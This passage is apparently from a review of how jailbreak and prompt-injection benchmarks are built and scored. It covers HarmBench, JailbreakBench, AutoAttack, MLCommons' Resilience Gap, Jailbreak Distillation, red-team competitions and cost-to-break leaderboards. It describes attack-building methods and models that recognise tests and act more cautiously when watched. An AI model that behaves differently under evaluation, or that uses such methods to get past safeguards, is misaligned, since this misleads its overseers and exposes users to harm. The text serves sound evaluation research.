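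*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withholds its attacks both to reduce overfitting and to avoid helping people who would misuse them. Only approved auditors and trusted researchers can see the evidence, which allows some checking, but MLCommons chooses who does it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even prompts that nobody has leaked can give themselves away. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model infers this from a prompt's wording or an artificial setting, and behaves more cautiously as a result, its score will be better than its behaviour with real users. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time in ordinary use but only 5% of the time when the model recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the test prompts, the measured ASR is:

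0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%

The wording of common safety tests makes them easy to recognise. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found far too many that make bad intentions obvious, such as requests that name a crime outright and ask for a tutorial. Even unskilled criminals rarely write like that. A model may refuse such requests because of the words alone, which affects the score in the same way as recognising the test would.

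Models may react to the form of a jailbreak in a similar way. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, and Maple and colleagues suggest this reaction as one of several possible reasons.

Testers could reduce the problem by using real users' requests. Ghosh and colleagues considered this almost impossible for AILuminate, because of users' privacy and the nature of the requests. They paid companies to write the prompts instead, so any writing habits that make those prompts recognisable are likely to appear in both the practice and official sets.

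## Standard pipelines for running the tests

Two teams can send the same requests to the same model and still report very different attack success rates, because the requests are only one part of a test. A standard pipeline also fixes how testers turn requests into test cases, how the target model generates its responses and how a judge scores them. It is usually shared software, so that researchers can test new attacks and defences under the same conditions as earlier ones.

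### The precedent in image classification

Researchers who work on adversarial examples were the first to build a standard testing pipeline. Many published defences had fallen to later attacks, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes much of this to badly configured tests. In the most popular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), the tester has to choose the size of each step along the gradient, and a poor choice weakens the attack and makes the defence look strong.

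PGD can also fail because of the error measure it normally uses, called cross-entropy. Suppose a classifier gives its top three classes scores of 10, 8 and 4, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is about 0.13, and it changes as the picture changes, so the attack can tell which direction to go. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier makes exactly the same decisions, but the cross-entropy is now so close to zero that the computer rounds its gradient to zero and the attack stalls. Croce and Hein therefore added a measure that ignores the scale:

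DLR = −(z_y − z_other)/(z_1 − z_3)

- z_y is the score of the correct class.
- z_other is the highest score among the other classes.
- z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall.

In the example, this gives −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −0.33 both before and after the multiplication. The attack succeeds when the value rises above zero.

Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the black-box Square Attack. Each works on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break, so a picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Users have nothing to tune. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case, a version that used slightly more computation found lower accuracy under attack than the developers had reported.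 They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack, which they run themselves on each submitted model. They exclude defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for every picture. Such defences often stop standard attacks without being much more robust, and testing them properly requires an attack designed by hand. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a reliable ranking to one open to every defence.

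AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of defences that meet these rules, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, including adaptive attacks by outsiders. The software also displays a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the white-box attacks managed. Square Attack uses less information than they do, so if it does better, something is probably wrong with the gradients. The warning was added because of a model whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, but running Square Attack alone from 30 random starting points reduced it to 7.4%.

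### HarmBench's three steps

Mazeika and colleagues built a similar pipeline for language models in 2024. An attack method first produces test cases for each behaviour. The target model then generates a 512-token response to each test case, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The length is fixed because differences in response length had distorted earlier comparisons. Finally, a judge that anyone can download decides whether the response shows the behaviour.

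They used this pipeline to run 18 attacks against 33 models, 24 open and nine closed. Every attack had a low success rate against at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. A paper that tests one attack on one model can therefore report accurate results that are misleading about both.

Earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. Mazeika and colleagues found no such relationship within six families of models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they found large differences between families. They concluded that training matters much more than size. Copyrighted text was an exception. The largest models reproduced it more often, probably because the smaller ones could not memorize it. These results date from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

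### JailbreakBench leaves the attack open

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao and colleagues standardised the testing but not the attacks, because they expected a good attack to differ from one defence to the next. Their software fixes the system prompts, response length, decoding method (greedy) and judge, and includes five defences. Attackers can produce inputs by any method and then submit them for scoring.

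The benchmark stores these inputs along with the model's responses, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of queries. Anyone who doubts a result can read the responses without running the attack again. Chao and colleagues don't allow submissions to use the benchmark's judge. They may check entries by hand and flag those with many false positives. They also flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of a matching set of harmless requests.

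HarmBench and JailbreakBench both tested GCG on the same small Meta model, with very different results:

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 510 | 100 |
| Response length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Judge | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 70B with written instructions |
| Attack programs | Part of the pipeline | Chosen by the attacker |
| GCG's success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat | 31.8% | 3% |

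Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures for GCG mainly to harder behaviours and a more conservative judge. On 300 expert-labelled examples, their judge agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for HarmBench's, which had trouble with harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. Each benchmark can be internally consistent, but differences in behaviours and judges still make it hard to compare scores between them.

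Two tests that use the same named attack can also differ in how many attempts they allow. When Chao and colleagues ran PAIR, it could try 30 lines of attack with up to three rounds each, or 90 responses. Nguyen and colleagues allowed it three lines of three rounds, or nine responses, and said they were not trying to reproduce the original scores.

### Errors in the software

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox with 12 attacks and 13 judges, and documents mistakes in earlier software that affected scores. One mistake involves attacks such as GCG, which search for a sequence of tokens. A chatbot's users can send only text, which the provider's software splits into tokens, and sometimes no text will produce the sequence the search found. Earlier tools checked only the added suffix for this problem, so they missed cases where its last characters merged with whatever came next. Checking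 the whole conversation revealed extra unusable inputs in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs. An attack that relies on one of these inputs can succeed in a test but not against a real chatbot.

Other mistakes made attacks look weaker. Fixing details such as the handling of spaces and end-of-turn markers raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the attack, model and requests unchanged.

Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same response twice. When a widely used library processed inputs of different lengths together, Llama 3.1 8B's responses matched those it gave to the same inputs processed individually only 19% of the time. The toolbox raised this to 71%. Some models' conversation templates also insert the current date, so a test repeated on another day uses a slightly different input. The toolbox saves every token the model receives, which lets other researchers find such differences.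 It also records the computation used to search for an attack separately from that used to sample responses repeatedly. It focuses on open-weight models and does not yet directly support defences added around a model.

### Rebuilding 30 published attacks

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents turn published jailbreaks into modules for one shared program. One agent plans the module from the paper, another writes the code, and a third checks the code line by line against the plan. This took an average of 28 minutes per attack. The team then ran each rebuilt attack under conditions as close as possible to those in the original paper. The table gives two well-known attacks, then the one that gained most and the one that fell furthest short:

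| Attack | Target model | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62% | 64% | +2 points |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | −8 points |
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | 68% | 88% | +20 points |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | 72% | 56% | −16 points |

The 30 rebuilt attacks scored an average of 0.26 points higher than the published figures. This average understates the mismatch because high and low results cancel out. The typical difference, ignoring direction, was just under six points. Eighteen attacks came within five points of their published figures, and six were more than ten points away.

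The procedure also favoured high scores. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, another agent tried to find and repair the fault, but nobody did the same for attacks that scored too high. Without these repairs, the average would probably have been one or two points below the published rates. SATA-MLM's 20-point gain came partly from more retries, so the rebuilt attack differed slightly from the original.

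A close match under the original conditions shows that a published number is reproducible, but it doesn't make results from two papers comparable. To get comparable results, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models with the same requests and the same judge. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 on average 29.5% of the time, but the rate for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. The average for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was only 9%, yet one attack succeeded 82% of the time. HarmBench's finding that no attack or defence works everywhere therefore held for a newer set of models. A small suite of attacks could easily have missed the most effective ones.

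### MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark and the Resilience Gap

MLCommons' *Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by Maple and colleagues, compares each model's responses to plain requests with its responses to the same requests under attack. The team used 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, and eight open-weight models chosen mainly by how often people download them. They implemented 12 published attacks but left one out of the results because the judge could not handle it.

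The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

NVR is the non-violating rate, the percentage of responses that the judge considers safe. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, so the gap is 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points. It varied widely by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
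|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Models refused plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, so the attacks had more refusals to overcome there. The low baseline rates are based on few unsafe responses, though. With 24 requests to each of eight models, a rate of 1.56% is three unsafe responses out of 192.

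A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. One that goes from 40% unsafe responses to 42% has a gap of only two points, but it is much less safe than one that goes from 1% to 10%, a gap of nine. The 11.08% is also not a general estimate of unsafe behaviour, because the team picked requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in an earlier screening.

MLCommons introduced the Resilience Gap in version 0.5 of the benchmark, in October 2025. All 39 models in that version's results did worse under attack than on plain requests, and the average gap for text models was 19.8 points. The fall to 7.57 doesn't show that models became safer, because MLCommons had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge.

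### Three models that looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues offer three main explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data. The models may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused because of it. They may have failed to understand a disguised request, in which case the harmless response has nothing to do with safety. Or they may have given harmful responses in a disguised form that the judge failed to decode.

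The benchmark also makes negative gaps more likely by averaging the results of all attacks. Role-play and template attacks led to unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, but several other categories did so only 12% to 15% of the time. These weak attacks lower the score, whereas a real attacker would drop them. AutoAttack's rule of counting any success would avoid this. If testers counted a request as broken when the plain version or any attack worked, the rate under attack could never be lower than the baseline. However, every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a failed attack for a success.

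The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. This seems to contradict HarmBench's finding about size, but HarmBench compared models within families, whereas the models here also differ in developer and age. The result also depends on the size cutoff. Gemma 4 31B is right at the 31-billion-parameter boundary, and counting it as a smaller model would bring that group's average below 16 points.

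### A judge that flags safe answers

The benchmark's judge is a group of language models. Measured against human labels, it classified 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, which tends to increase false alarms.

These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, it would rate at least 37.9% of responses unsafe even for a perfectly safe model, but the benchmark's reported figures are 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most. They came from only 15 requests, and after nine people had labelled a first batch of 40, one person labelled the other 819. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

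The judge's mistakes could create a gap where none exists. Suppose that 5% of responses are unsafe both with and without an attack, and that the judge flags 83.6% of them. If it also wrongly flags 7% of safe responses to plain requests and 15% of safe responses to the stranger inputs that attacks produce, it will report unsafe rates of 10.8% without an attack and 18.4% with one, which are almost the published figures. There is no evidence that this happened, but ruling it out would require human labels from both conditions.

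MLCommons grades each model by dividing its rate of unsafe responses by that of a reference model, partly to cancel out errors that affect both, but false alarms don't cancel out. If 2% of a model's responses and 10% of the reference model's are unsafe, the model's rate is one fifth of the reference rate. With a judge that also flags 10% of safe responses, the measured rates would be about 11.5% and 17.4%, and the model's grade would drop from "Very Good" to "Good". Maple and colleagues say that readers should not treat the absolute rates as precise, and they withheld results for individual models by type of harm because they could not yet give proper margins of error.

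### One test for everyone to aim at

A shared pipeline makes results comparable, but it also lets developers tailor their defences to one known test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that a simple detector could spot almost all of the images that AutoAttack had altered, while other attacks were harder to detect. The paper argues that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong in its default setting, but the result also means that a developer could stop almost all of AutoAttack's images with a detector that works less well against other attacks.

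Attackers can also tailor their methods to a standard. Croce and colleagues noted that researchers kept testing new attacks on the same two defended models, and suspected that some attacks had overfitted to them. On one of the two, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The RobustBench team released more than 80 models, partly to give attackers a wider range of targets.

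Tramèr and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They found that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. RobustBench deals with this by excluding the defences that standard attacks handle worst. A benchmark for language models can hardly do the same, because it would have to exclude ordinary chatbots, which choose their words partly at random and often have filters around them.

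Without a shared pipeline, each team chooses its own settings, and those choices can change a score as much as a real improvement would. AutoAttack showed that developers had overestimated almost every defence it was run on. It is also harder to memorise than a list of inputs, since it computes new ones for each model. AutoAttack put the accuracy of the top model on an early RobustBench leaderboard at 66.58%, and adding another strong attack lowered it only to 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark in its field, but criticises the leaderboard for leaving out ordinary undefended models, which would show how much the defences reduce accuracy.

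This success may not carry over to language models. In RobustBench, attackers may change each pixel only slightly, so a few good search methods can cover much of what is possible. Someone attacking a chatbot can write almost anything, and the 0% to 94% range for GPT-5.1 shows how much the result depends on which attacks a suite includes. A standard pipeline for language models is therefore better at revealing weak defences than at confirming strong ones, so developers whose defences pass it still need to run adaptive tests.

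Two newer projects reduce the reliance on a single fixed test. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably breaking each one. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A cost estimate contains no list of inputs for developers to train on, but it depends on the attackers' skill. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with the company's own adversarial test, and measures how well models answer harmless requests as well as how well they refuse harmful ones. Tuning a model to one of the five tests would improve only part of its result.

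### Open code and withheld attacks

Other researchers can check a pipeline most easily if its code, attacks and judge are public, but publishing them also helps criminals, as well as developers who want a better score. Chao and colleagues published theirs, arguing that the code for most attacks was already available, that people could find most of the requested information with a search engine, and that developers could train safer models on the stored inputs. They shared their results with leading AI companies before publishing.

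Maple and colleagues withhold even the names of their attacks, along with the judge's component models and instructions, but they publish the judge's scoring rules and error rates. Nobody can take back a published attack, so they based each decision about what to publish on the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. Gray Swan also withholds the test items for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, to keep them out of training data.

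The results from *Jailbreak Foundry* partly support both sides. For five attacks, agents that could read the original code produced versions with an average ASR of 86.3%, compared with 66.5% when they had only the paper. Published code therefore helps a lot in reproducing a result, at least for complicated attacks. But withholding code gives limited protection. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable public code, and their rebuilt versions still succeeded between 75% and 96% of the time. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could help people misuse known attacks.

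MLCommons' test is also only partly secret, because its 264 requests come from the AILuminate practice set, which developers can obtain. Training on that set would probably improve a model's responses to the plain requests, which could widen its Resilience Gap. MLCommons plans to switch to the confidential official set. Reading the responses of the three models that looked safer under attack would probably be the quickest way to find out why they did, but only approved reviewers can do so for now.

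## Tests that are renewed or use live attackers

The attacks in a fixed test get older while developers keep tuning their models to them. Testers can instead replace the prompts regularly, or invite people to attack each new generation of models. These tests stay more current, but their scores may not be comparable from year to year.

### Jailbreak Distillation

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to build a new set of jailbreak prompts with little human work. In the main version, the steps are:

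1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench as starting points.
2. Choose some development models. The team used four small open-weight ones from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.
3. Run existing attacks, such as TAP, on every request with each development model. The results form a large pool of candidate prompts.
4. Try the candidates on all four development models and count how many models each one breaks.
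5. Keep the best 500 prompts and use the same 500 on every model under test.

The success rate depends on how prompts are selected from the pool. On ten models not used to build the set, 500 random prompts succeeded 53.1% of the time, and the 500 that had broken the most development models succeeded 81.8% of the time. But those 500 covered only 77.5% of the original requests. Another rule, which picks prompts for each request in turn, covered all of them and was better at telling models apart, though its success rate was lower, at 73.3%.

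The selection rule therefore partly accounts for the 81.8% success rate, which is weak evidence of how often a model would fail in ordinary use. The selection also relied on the judge's verdicts, so a prompt was more likely to be included if the judge mistook harmless answers to it for harmful ones.

In a wider test, the prompts succeeded more than 60% of the time against each of 13 held-out models, including OpenAI's o1 and models specialised in medicine and coding. The 13 did not include the study's most resistant model, a version of Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence, against which the prompts succeeded 7% of the time.

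To see how much the choice of development models mattered, the team rebuilt the set without the Llama models and then without the Gemma model. Success rates for held-out models from the missing family changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Leaving out any one family reversed the order of only two or three of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, while a new edition that shared no prompts with the first reversed four.

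These changes are slight, but the development models were all small and fairly easy to break, so the experiment could not show what a stronger development model would have added. The new edition also started from the same 200 requests and used the same attacks. A developer who had trained a model on HarmBench's behaviours would have an advantage in every edition until somebody changed the requests.

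### Public competitions

People can find attacks that no existing program would produce, as they did when Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The organisers hid the models' names.

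Participants wrote an injection, watched how the agent responded and revised the injection as often as they liked. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply did not reveal the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models look less secure when the results are counted by scenario. At least one attack worked on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini in all 37.

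The success rate per attempt depends on the participants as well as the models. Beginners' failed attempts lower it, and reusing a good template raises it. One participant submitted 63 variants of a single template, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout, so participants were apparently not running out of attacks.

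Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, almost never worked on Opus 4.5. This is a reason to doubt that prompts developed on four small models could test today's most resistant models.

The models also ranked differently under the stored attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been clearly the weakest under live attack, but the stored attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53%) than against it (45%). They succeeded only 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, so nobody had developed attacks for it. Once a competition ends, its attacks become another static set. Companies also received the attacks on their own models and can use them to strengthen later models.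 The organisers plan to hold a new edition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models, to keep the test current.

Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, uses attacks from such competitions in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. By December 2026 it had run 19 competitions and paid more than $1 million in prizes. The tracker's test items are private, and new competitions can supply replacements. In one benchmark, single jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon.

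In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and successfully attacked a model 157,308 times. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at all. The success rate was 2.8%, slightly below the 3.2% in the earlier competition. The lower rate does not show that models had become safer, because the models, tasks and participants had changed, and the 2.8% figure counts every message as an attempt.

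### The cost of breaking a model

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, gives its main result in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

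The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The team first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tested it on all 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

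Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages per jailbreak found. Attackers may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first. Their estimate is roughly:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

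They raise the result if the successful combinations are near-duplicates. The estimates by domain leave out biology for Grok and Gemini, where random search found nothing:

| How the cost is calculated | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per jailbreak found, all domains | $58 | $278 | None found |
| First jailbreak in one domain, with a quick screening test | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 |
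| First jailbreak in one domain, with every combination tested fully | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | Over $14,200 |

The claim that both weaker models broke for under $300 is therefore true only of the averages, but the models rank in the same order in every row.

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the average cost of finding a jailbreak by trying combinations at random. No one spent that amount on an attack. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. An attacker would then need at least 333 tries on average, and the $14,200 is the estimated cost of those tries. A lucky attacker would pay less. At a success rate of three in 1,000, the chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 100 tries is 26%.

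The same $14,200 appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, so the figure reflects the size of the test more than any one model's strength. The figure also covers only these 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, though they note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. "Held" therefore means a model withstood a large static test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that this does not certify a model as secure.

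The automated judges may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. In a sample of 600 responses with human labels, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed the same share in the main test, and the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The sample included 200 responses from older Anthropic and OpenAI models, but none was a real success, so it cannot show how often the judges miss successes against such models.

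### How a cost score can mislead

A developer can raise the estimated cost of breaking a model without making it safer. The formula includes the price per attempt, so doubling what customers pay for the model doubles the estimate. A developer could also train a model against the 67 techniques and leave it weak against others. FAR.AI showed companies an unredacted report before publication, which helps them fix weaknesses but also lets them learn more about what the test contains.

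Cost scores also go out of date, because models get cheaper to use and attackers get better tools. The attacker's skill already makes a large difference. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with 6.3% of the random combinations for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini. An attacker with that experience would need roughly one-twelfth as many tries for Grok and one twenty-sixth as many for Gemini. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they appear and to add attacks to later versions.

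Testers can also measure the working time an attack takes, which does not depend on what a company charges. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though testers still broke every system eventually. A drawback of this measure is that it depends on who is doing the work.

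FAR.AI's leaderboard includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would do well on it. The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 does include harmless requests. It combines the company's own adversarial test with versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

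Suppose refusing harmful requests had two thirds of the weight and answering harmless ones had the rest. A model that refused everything would score 67, and one that handled 90% of each kind correctly would score 90. Making the second model more cautious, so that it refused 99% of harmful requests but answered only 80% of harmless ones, would raise its score to about 93. The index therefore limits the reward for refusing too much but does not remove it. Developers can also train on the four public tests. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions, which will again make old and new scores harder to compare.

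### Putting two editions on one scale

Suppose model A had an ASR of 27% on the 2025 edition of a test, and model B had the same ASR on the 2026 edition. The models may be equally safe, or B may be safer but have faced harder prompts. Exam boards have the same problem when they set new questions every year. One solution is to repeat some of the old questions, called anchor items, and use them to work out how much harder the new ones are.

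Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method for doing this. A common version gives the probability of a safe response as:

P(safe) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's ability, which here means how well it resists harmful requests.
- b is the prompt's difficulty. A model with θ equal to b responds safely half the time.
- a is the prompt's discrimination, meaning how sharply the probability changes as θ passes b.

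Suppose that every prompt has a discrimination of 1, that the anchors have a difficulty of 0, and that the results are:

| | ASR on the anchors | ASR on the edition's other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 2025 edition | 27% | 27% |
| Model B, 2026 edition | 12% | 27% |

Model A responds safely to 73% of the anchors and Model B to 88%, which correspond to θ values of 1 and 2. Since B fails on 27% of the new prompts, their difficulty must be about 1. Model A would be expected to fail on half of them, so B is safer even though the two headline scores are equal. With only 20 anchors, the difference between the models' anchor failure rates, 27% and 12%, could easily be chance, but with 100 it probably would not be.

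Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. The team wanted to shorten and audit existing tests rather than link editions, but they note that the method keeps models on a common scale even when each answers different items. About ten items, chosen one at a time based on the model's previous answers, were enough to estimate a model's HarmBench score well. Testers could therefore run old models on a new edition using only a few items.

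The study also shows why linking could go wrong. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether they answer harmless requests. Anchors for one of these tests would therefore be misleading for the other. Resistance to jailbreaks may need several scales too, since R2D2 resisted GCG well but not PAIR or TAP. If a new edition adds a family of attacks that the anchors don't cover, the anchors cannot show how difficult those attacks are.

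Estimates for individual items can also be unreliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination, because some had been picked by chance. A correction that pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values raised the share kept to 76%.

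Anchors also become less useful as models improve. The information an item provides about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance of a safe response. If a is 1, this is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 99%, so testers would need about 25 times as many of the easier items for the same precision. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that models often score near the maximum on safety benchmarks. Testers would therefore have to replace the anchors gradually, linking each edition to the one before. Errors accumulate across these links, so if each has an independent standard error of 0.2 on the θ scale, the standard error across four links is 0.4.

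### Would developers tune to the anchors?

Anchors are the only part of a renewed test that developers can expect to see again, so they are an obvious target for training. The results in the table could also arise if models A and B were equally resistant, the new prompts were no harder than the old ones, and B's developer had trained it on the anchors. The calculation would then wrongly credit B with an improvement and overestimate the difficulty of the new prompts, which would inflate the score of any other model tested only on those prompts. A leaked anchor can therefore distort the results more than an ordinary leaked prompt.

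Keeping the anchors private and mixing them with the other prompts would help. Testers could also look for models that do suspiciously well on the anchors. In one experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be especially cautious on only some HarmBench items, then checked for improbable patterns, such as safe answers to hard items and unsafe answers to easy ones. The check flagged at least 90% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Training on anchors might leave a similar pattern, but the experiment did not test this, and the team warns that a model trained to evade such checks might pass them.

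Testers can also keep a group of old open-weight models and run them on every new edition to estimate how difficult the new prompts are without reusing old ones. The parameters of those copies never change, so no developer can tune them to the new edition. But if a new prompt breaks every old model, testers can tell that it is hard but can't measure how hard.

In a live competition, old models would also be easier targets because participants already know their weaknesses. The attackers' success rate against an old model might double just because a good template had become public. If the organisers concluded from this that attackers had improved in general, they would give the new models too much credit for resisting them.
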